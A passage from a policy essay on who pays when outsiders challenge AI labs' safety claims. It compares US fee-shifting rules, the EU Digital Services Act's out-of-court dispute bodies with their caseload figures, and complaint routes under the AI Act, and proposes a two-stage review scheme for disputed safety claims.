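Suppose a software company buys access to an AI model after reading the lab's safety report, loses customers when the model misbehaves, and sues the lab. It alleges that the lab tested an earlier version of the model and presented the results as applying to the released one. This allegation is sound because two of the lab's documents contradict each other. The company also alleges that executives invented all the test results, but its only evidence is a chatbot's statement that they did. The lab spends $50,000 defending itself solely against the sound allegation, $20,000 solely against the baseless one, and $30,000 on witnesses and documents it would have needed for the sound allegation anyway.

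The last column of the table assumes that the company sued under a law with the civil-rights fee standard. An ordinary dispute between businesses wouldn't involve such a law.

| | Rule 11, 1983 version | Rule 11, 1993 version | Christiansburg and Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of dropping the baseless allegation | No guaranteed protection | Blocks the lab's motion if done within 21 days | Limits what the company might owe to costs the lab has already incurred |
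| If the judge finds the allegation frivolous | Must impose a sanction | May impose a sanction | May award fees |
| Most the company could owe the lab | Perhaps $100,000 | What is needed to deter a repeat | $20,000 |
| Company's own legal fees if it wins on the sound allegation | Pays them itself | Pays them itself | Lab ordinarily pays |

The 1983 text allowed a judge to charge expenses that the other side incurred "because of the filing of the pleading". Depending on how strict the judge was, the sanction could have ranged from a reprimand to the expenses caused by the whole complaint. The typical awards in the Center's study suggest that the company would have paid far less than $100,000, but its lawyer couldn't have promised that.

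The civil-rights standard fits this complaint best because the company's payment depends on what the baseless allegation cost the lab. If the company won on the sound allegation after spending $60,000 on it, the lab would ordinarily owe the company $60,000, and the company might owe the lab $20,000. If the company lost on both allegations, it would owe at most $20,000, compared with $100,000 under a loser-pays rule.

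The withdrawal period gives the company an easy way to correct its mistake, but the lab could also use it as a threat. If the lab's motion attacked both the mistaken allegation and the sound one, the company would have 21 days to decide whether a judge might call the sound one frivolous too, and a cautious lawyer might advise dropping both.

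## Charging only the company or the abuser: European complaint rules

Under the American civil-rights standard, a plaintiff with a reasonable case needn't fear having to pay the company's legal bill, but she still has to find a lawyer and go to court. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives social media users a cheaper option. If Facebook deletes a user's post, the user can get an independent decision for little or nothing, and Facebook normally pays for the review even if it wins. The law covers decisions about online content and accounts, so nobody can use it to dispute an AI lab's safety claim. But it has been running long enough to show what happens when outsiders can contest a large technology company's decisions at the company's expense.

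### The platform pays for the referee

Under Article 21 of the DSA, national regulators certify *dispute bodies*, which must be independent and have the necessary expertise. A user can ask one to review a platform's decision to remove her post, suspend her account, or leave up something she reported. She doesn't have to appeal to the platform first, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. The dispute body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage with it in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision, and either side can still go to court.

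The cost rule, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, favors the user heavily.

| Outcome | Who pays the dispute body | Who pays the user's expenses |
|---|---|---|
| User wins | Platform | Platform, if they are reasonable |
| Platform wins | Usually the platform | User |
| Platform wins, and the user "manifestly acted in bad faith" | Platform, but the user may have to repay it | User |

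A dispute body can charge users a nominal fee, which works as a small deposit if the platform has to repay it when the user wins. Most bodies charge users nothing. According to the law firm Freshfields, they typically bill the platform whatever the outcome, though the bill can't exceed the body's costs.

Article 23 requires a platform to warn anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints through its own channels, and then to stop processing that person's submissions for a reasonable period. According to the law's preamble, a complaint is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see that without any substantive analysis. Before suspending someone, the platform must weigh at least the number of unfounded submissions, their share of the person's total, the seriousness of the misuse and its consequences, and the person's intent, if it can tell. It must also publish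 its policy on misuse, with examples and the length of suspensions.

Considering the share of reports that are hopeless protects people who send many good ones. A charity that sends 1,000 reports, 50 of them hopeless, has sent as many hopeless reports as a crank who sends 50, all of them hopeless. But the charity's share is 5% and the crank's is 100%.

Someone suspended for unfounded complaints temporarily loses access to the complaint channel but keeps their account. A researcher whose other work depends on a lab's models would have much less to fear from such a suspension than from a ban.

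The table applies both rules to challenges to a lab's safety claims, as if the DSA covered them.

| Challenger | Could he or she owe the lab money? | Could the lab stop reading his or her complaints? |
|---|---|---|
| Student who honestly misread a refusal rate | No | No |
| Teacher who believes a chatbot's "confession" | No, because he is sincere | Only if he keeps sending similar complaints after a warning |
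| Security firm that threatens to publish a working jailbreak | No, if the reviewer upholds its report | No, because the report is well founded |
| Someone who sends hundreds of invented reports | Yes, if the reviewer finds manifest bad faith | Yes, after a warning |

The firm avoids the charge because bad faith matters under Article 21 only when the user also loses. This rule encourages people to submit valid reports even if their motives are bad, and leaves extortion to the criminal law.

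### What users won, and what nobody reviewed

Figures from three dispute bodies give a fairly good picture of the caseload. Appeals Centre Europe, certified in Ireland, publishes its figures in its *Transparency Report* (2026). *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives the figures for User Rights, a German body where Eder and Russo work. Austria's body reports its own in RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026).

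| | Appeals Centre Europe | User Rights | RTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Disputes received | More than 24,000 | 8,749 | 1,004 |
| Share it couldn't take | About half | 49% | 8% |
| Decisions against the platform, after a review of the substance | 59% | 72% | Not reported |

Many of the disputes that these bodies turned away were outside their remit, such as those about hacked accounts, or were missing necessary information, so they weren't necessarily frivolous.

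The 59% is far above curl's confirmed rate of about 15% in its good years, even though filing was free in both cases. But the 59% covers only 2,907 of Appeals Centre Europe's roughly 10,300 decisions. In the other 72%, the platform didn't supply the disputed content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. The share of all cases that users deserved to win could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if the platforms were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one.

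Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in 35% of those. So the true figure for all disputes may well be lower than 59%, though the platforms may have withheld content in cases they expected to lose.

People who filed in bulk did at least as well as everyone else. Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed and won 68% of them, compared with 63% for all disputes about content that a platform had left up. A strict limit on complaints per person would have silenced some of the most reliable complainants.

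I found no published count of users whom a dispute body judged to have acted in bad faith. 

Appeals Centre Europe doesn't give one. *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), from the dispute bodies' joint association, the ODS Network, says that submissions so far did not suggest "concerning patterns" of abuse. The network's members earn a fee for each dispute, so they have a reason to play the problem down. Abuse may also be more common at the earlier stage, when people send notices to the platform. The web publishing company Automattic complains in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit both the DSA and American copyright notices.

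Dispute bodies still handle a tiny share of complaints. According to the European Commission, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Since the DSA took effect, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Free internal appeals can evidently correct many mistakes when the company has little at stake in each one, but a lab has much more at stake when someone disputes the claim that justified a release.

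### Decisions that a platform can ignore

User Rights tracks how often platforms handle content as it recommends, including cases where it agreed with the platform. In 2025 the rate was 65% overall, nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% of those against Meta.

Appeals Centre Europe doesn't receive consistent information about what platforms do with its decisions. It issued more than 1,000 decisions to the three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Its chief executive argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) that the decisions are still valuable because together they reveal recurring failures, which regulators can use when they assess a platform's wider risks. That is plausible for a watchdog group collecting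 evidence, but it does little for a user who wants her account back.

Suppose a user spends €10 worth of time on a dispute and would value success at €200. At User Rights' success rates, she can expect to gain €128 from a dispute with TikTok and less than €4 from one with Meta. A nonrefundable €5 fee would hardly affect her decision about TikTok, but she would then expect to lose money on a dispute with Meta. The fee would therefore protect the company that ignores decisions more than the one that follows them.

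The cost rule also gives platforms little reason to take part. Suppose a dispute body charges a platform €100 however a case ends, and finding the deleted post would take €20 of staff time. The platform would pay €120 to defend its decision but only €100 if it stayed silent, and it can ignore the result if it loses by default.

A discount for correcting a mistake early would help, and some dispute bodies already charge less when a platform reverses itself during a dispute. At User Rights, 36% of completed cases ended with an early correction. Charging platforms extra for not responding would be harder, because a dispute body can't charge more than its costs and an unanswered case takes less work than a full review. A regulator would have to impose that penalty instead.

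### The platforms' objections

Before there was much data, the industry group CCIA Europe warned in its *Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that people could flood the system with baseless disputes or take the same dispute to several bodies, while platforms paid for all of them. It asked for limits on fees and suggested charging users a small amount, refunded if their claim was legitimate. A year later, a partnership that includes Google, Meta and TikTok repeated the warnings about abuse and rising costs, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025).

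The ODS Network replies that regulators already examine its members' fees, and that one person filing many complaints isn't in itself abuse. It thinks platforms should have to prove that a dispute is a duplicate, since only the platform can see that the same decision has gone to two bodies. It also wants payment for default decisions, because they result from the platform's refusal to cooperate.

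The dispute bodies are right that volume is a poor test of abuse, as the three civil society groups show. But the platforms have a valid concern about incentives. A body earns more when it attracts more disputes, and users choose which body to use, so a reputation for siding with users can increase its income. CCIA Europe called this a risk of forum-shopping. A regulator could remove that risk by assigning disputes to bodies at random.

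Funding can also raise suspicion that a dispute body favors the company. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded, according to Tech Policy Press. Its results show little sign of favoritism, since among disputes over content left up, it ruled against Meta's Instagram more often than against any other platform.

Platforms also give reasons for withholding evidence. YouTube said that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two later signed an agreement, and YouTube sent its first content for review. Other platforms have refused to share evidence because they had suspended a user for "behaviour" rather than content. The ODS Network accepts this reason for offenses such as spreading malware,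 but objects when the "behaviour" is posting content.

### Who can complain about an AI company

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of Article 21. It gives outsiders three ways to ask officials to look into a company. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, all three became available on August 2, 2026. Two go through the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

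| | Article 85 complaint | Article 89 complaint | Article 90 alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | Any person or organization with grounds to suspect a breach | A "downstream provider", which builds a general-purpose model into its own AI system | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office |
| Who receives it | A national market surveillance authority | The AI Office | The AI Office |
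| What it must contain | The article has no list | The model provider's contact point, the facts, the rules at issue and why the provider broke them | The model provider's contact point, the facts and the reasons for the alert |
| Does it have to allege a breach? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is an answer owed? | The authority must take the complaint into account and follow its own procedures, but owes no ruling | The article doesn't require one | The Commission may investigate but doesn't have to |

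None of the three articles sets a filing fee or a penalty for a mistaken complaint. As in California, officials handle weak complaints mainly by choosing which complaints to pursue.

Article 85 gives a broad right to complain to national authorities, but many safety claims concern general-purpose models, and only the Commission can enforce the rules on those. If the student complains to a national authority that a lab misjudged its model's risks, the authority can ask the Commission to act, but Article 85 does not require the authority to do so.

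She can't use Article 89 unless she supplies an AI system. The software company that bought access to a model after reading the lab's safety report could use it if it had built the model into its product. The company would have to explain which rule the lab broke, which would screen out people who are merely angry about a product. But the company depends on the lab for its model, so it may hesitate to complain.

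Article 90 is the best fit for a dispute about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. To send an alert, the panel needs only a reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the law's criteria for a model with systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents and run its own tests on the model, with access to the source code if necessary. The reviewers who thought Anthropic had consulted too few experts on chemical and biological weapons couldn't send an alert, but they could try to persuade a panel member to propose one. The panel's experts would then screen the complaint free of charge, although they have no duty to read what challengers send.

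Employees have a stronger position because the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to reports of violations. Under those rules, the authority must normally tell the employee within three months what it has done or plans to do.

The division of work between national authorities and the AI Office may also change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a lab's chatbot. Anyone planning a complaint can check the current consolidated law to see which office is responsible.

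### Adapting the cost rule to safety claims

If a government wanted to give challengers of safety claims a free referee, as Article 21 does for social media users, it would first have to decide what happens when a lab withholds evidence. Under the dispute bodies' practice, the challenger would win by default. The teacher with the chatbot's "confession" could then get a ruling that a lab had hidden its model's ability to design viruses, just because the lab hadn't answered him.

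A better default for safety claims would be a public finding that the lab had failed to substantiate its claim, issued only after the reviewer had decided that the challenge had a reasonable basis. The reviewer would also need secure access to the evidence. Labs already let embedded assessors see confidential material on company equipment, and a reviewer could work the same way. The rules would have to limit redactions so that a lab couldn't remove the reasons for a decision against it.

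Expertise is harder to supply. A trained reviewer can compare a Facebook post with Facebook's written rules, but a dispute over a biological risk rating may need several specialists and new tests. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,000 decisions in a year, far more than the small expert panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose could handle.

Reviews would therefore need two stages. Suppose a full review costs $30,000. If every challenge triggered one, 100 challenges would cost a lab $3 million, and a rival could impose that cost without paying anything. If a generalist first read each challenge for $500 and sent specialists only the ten with a reasonable basis, the total would be $350,000. A large lab could easily afford that, but a start-up might not, so the rule should probably cover only large developers, as most of SB 53 does.

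The last difficulty is that a false safety claim may have no particular victim. Under the DSA, a person who has reported a post can dispute a platform's refusal to remove it without showing that the post harmed her. Such disputes made up 39% of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible caseload. Similarly, anyone who has asked a lab in writing to correct a specific claim could gain the right to a review.

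The rule would have to treat a long silence as a refusal, or a lab could block reviews by never replying. The dispute bodies want EU regulators to confirm the same principle for platforms that ignore users' reports. Since thousands of people could dispute the same claim, a lab should pay for only one review of it unless a later challenger brings new evidence or a different argument. Article 21 already lets a platform decline a dispute if an earlier one about the same information, on the same grounds, has been resolved.

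Reimbursement would matter more for safety researchers than for most social media users, because their tests are expensive. If a lab had to repay the careful researcher's $900 when she won, the chance of success she needs to break even would fall from 90% to 47%. The bounty hunter's would stay at about 1%.

The DSA requires the platform to repay reasonable expenses that a winning user "has paid". That may not include her own time, and the ODS Network has asked regulators to clarify what counts. A rule for safety claims could set a standard hourly rate and a cap, so that a researcher would know before she started how much of her work the lab might have to pay for.
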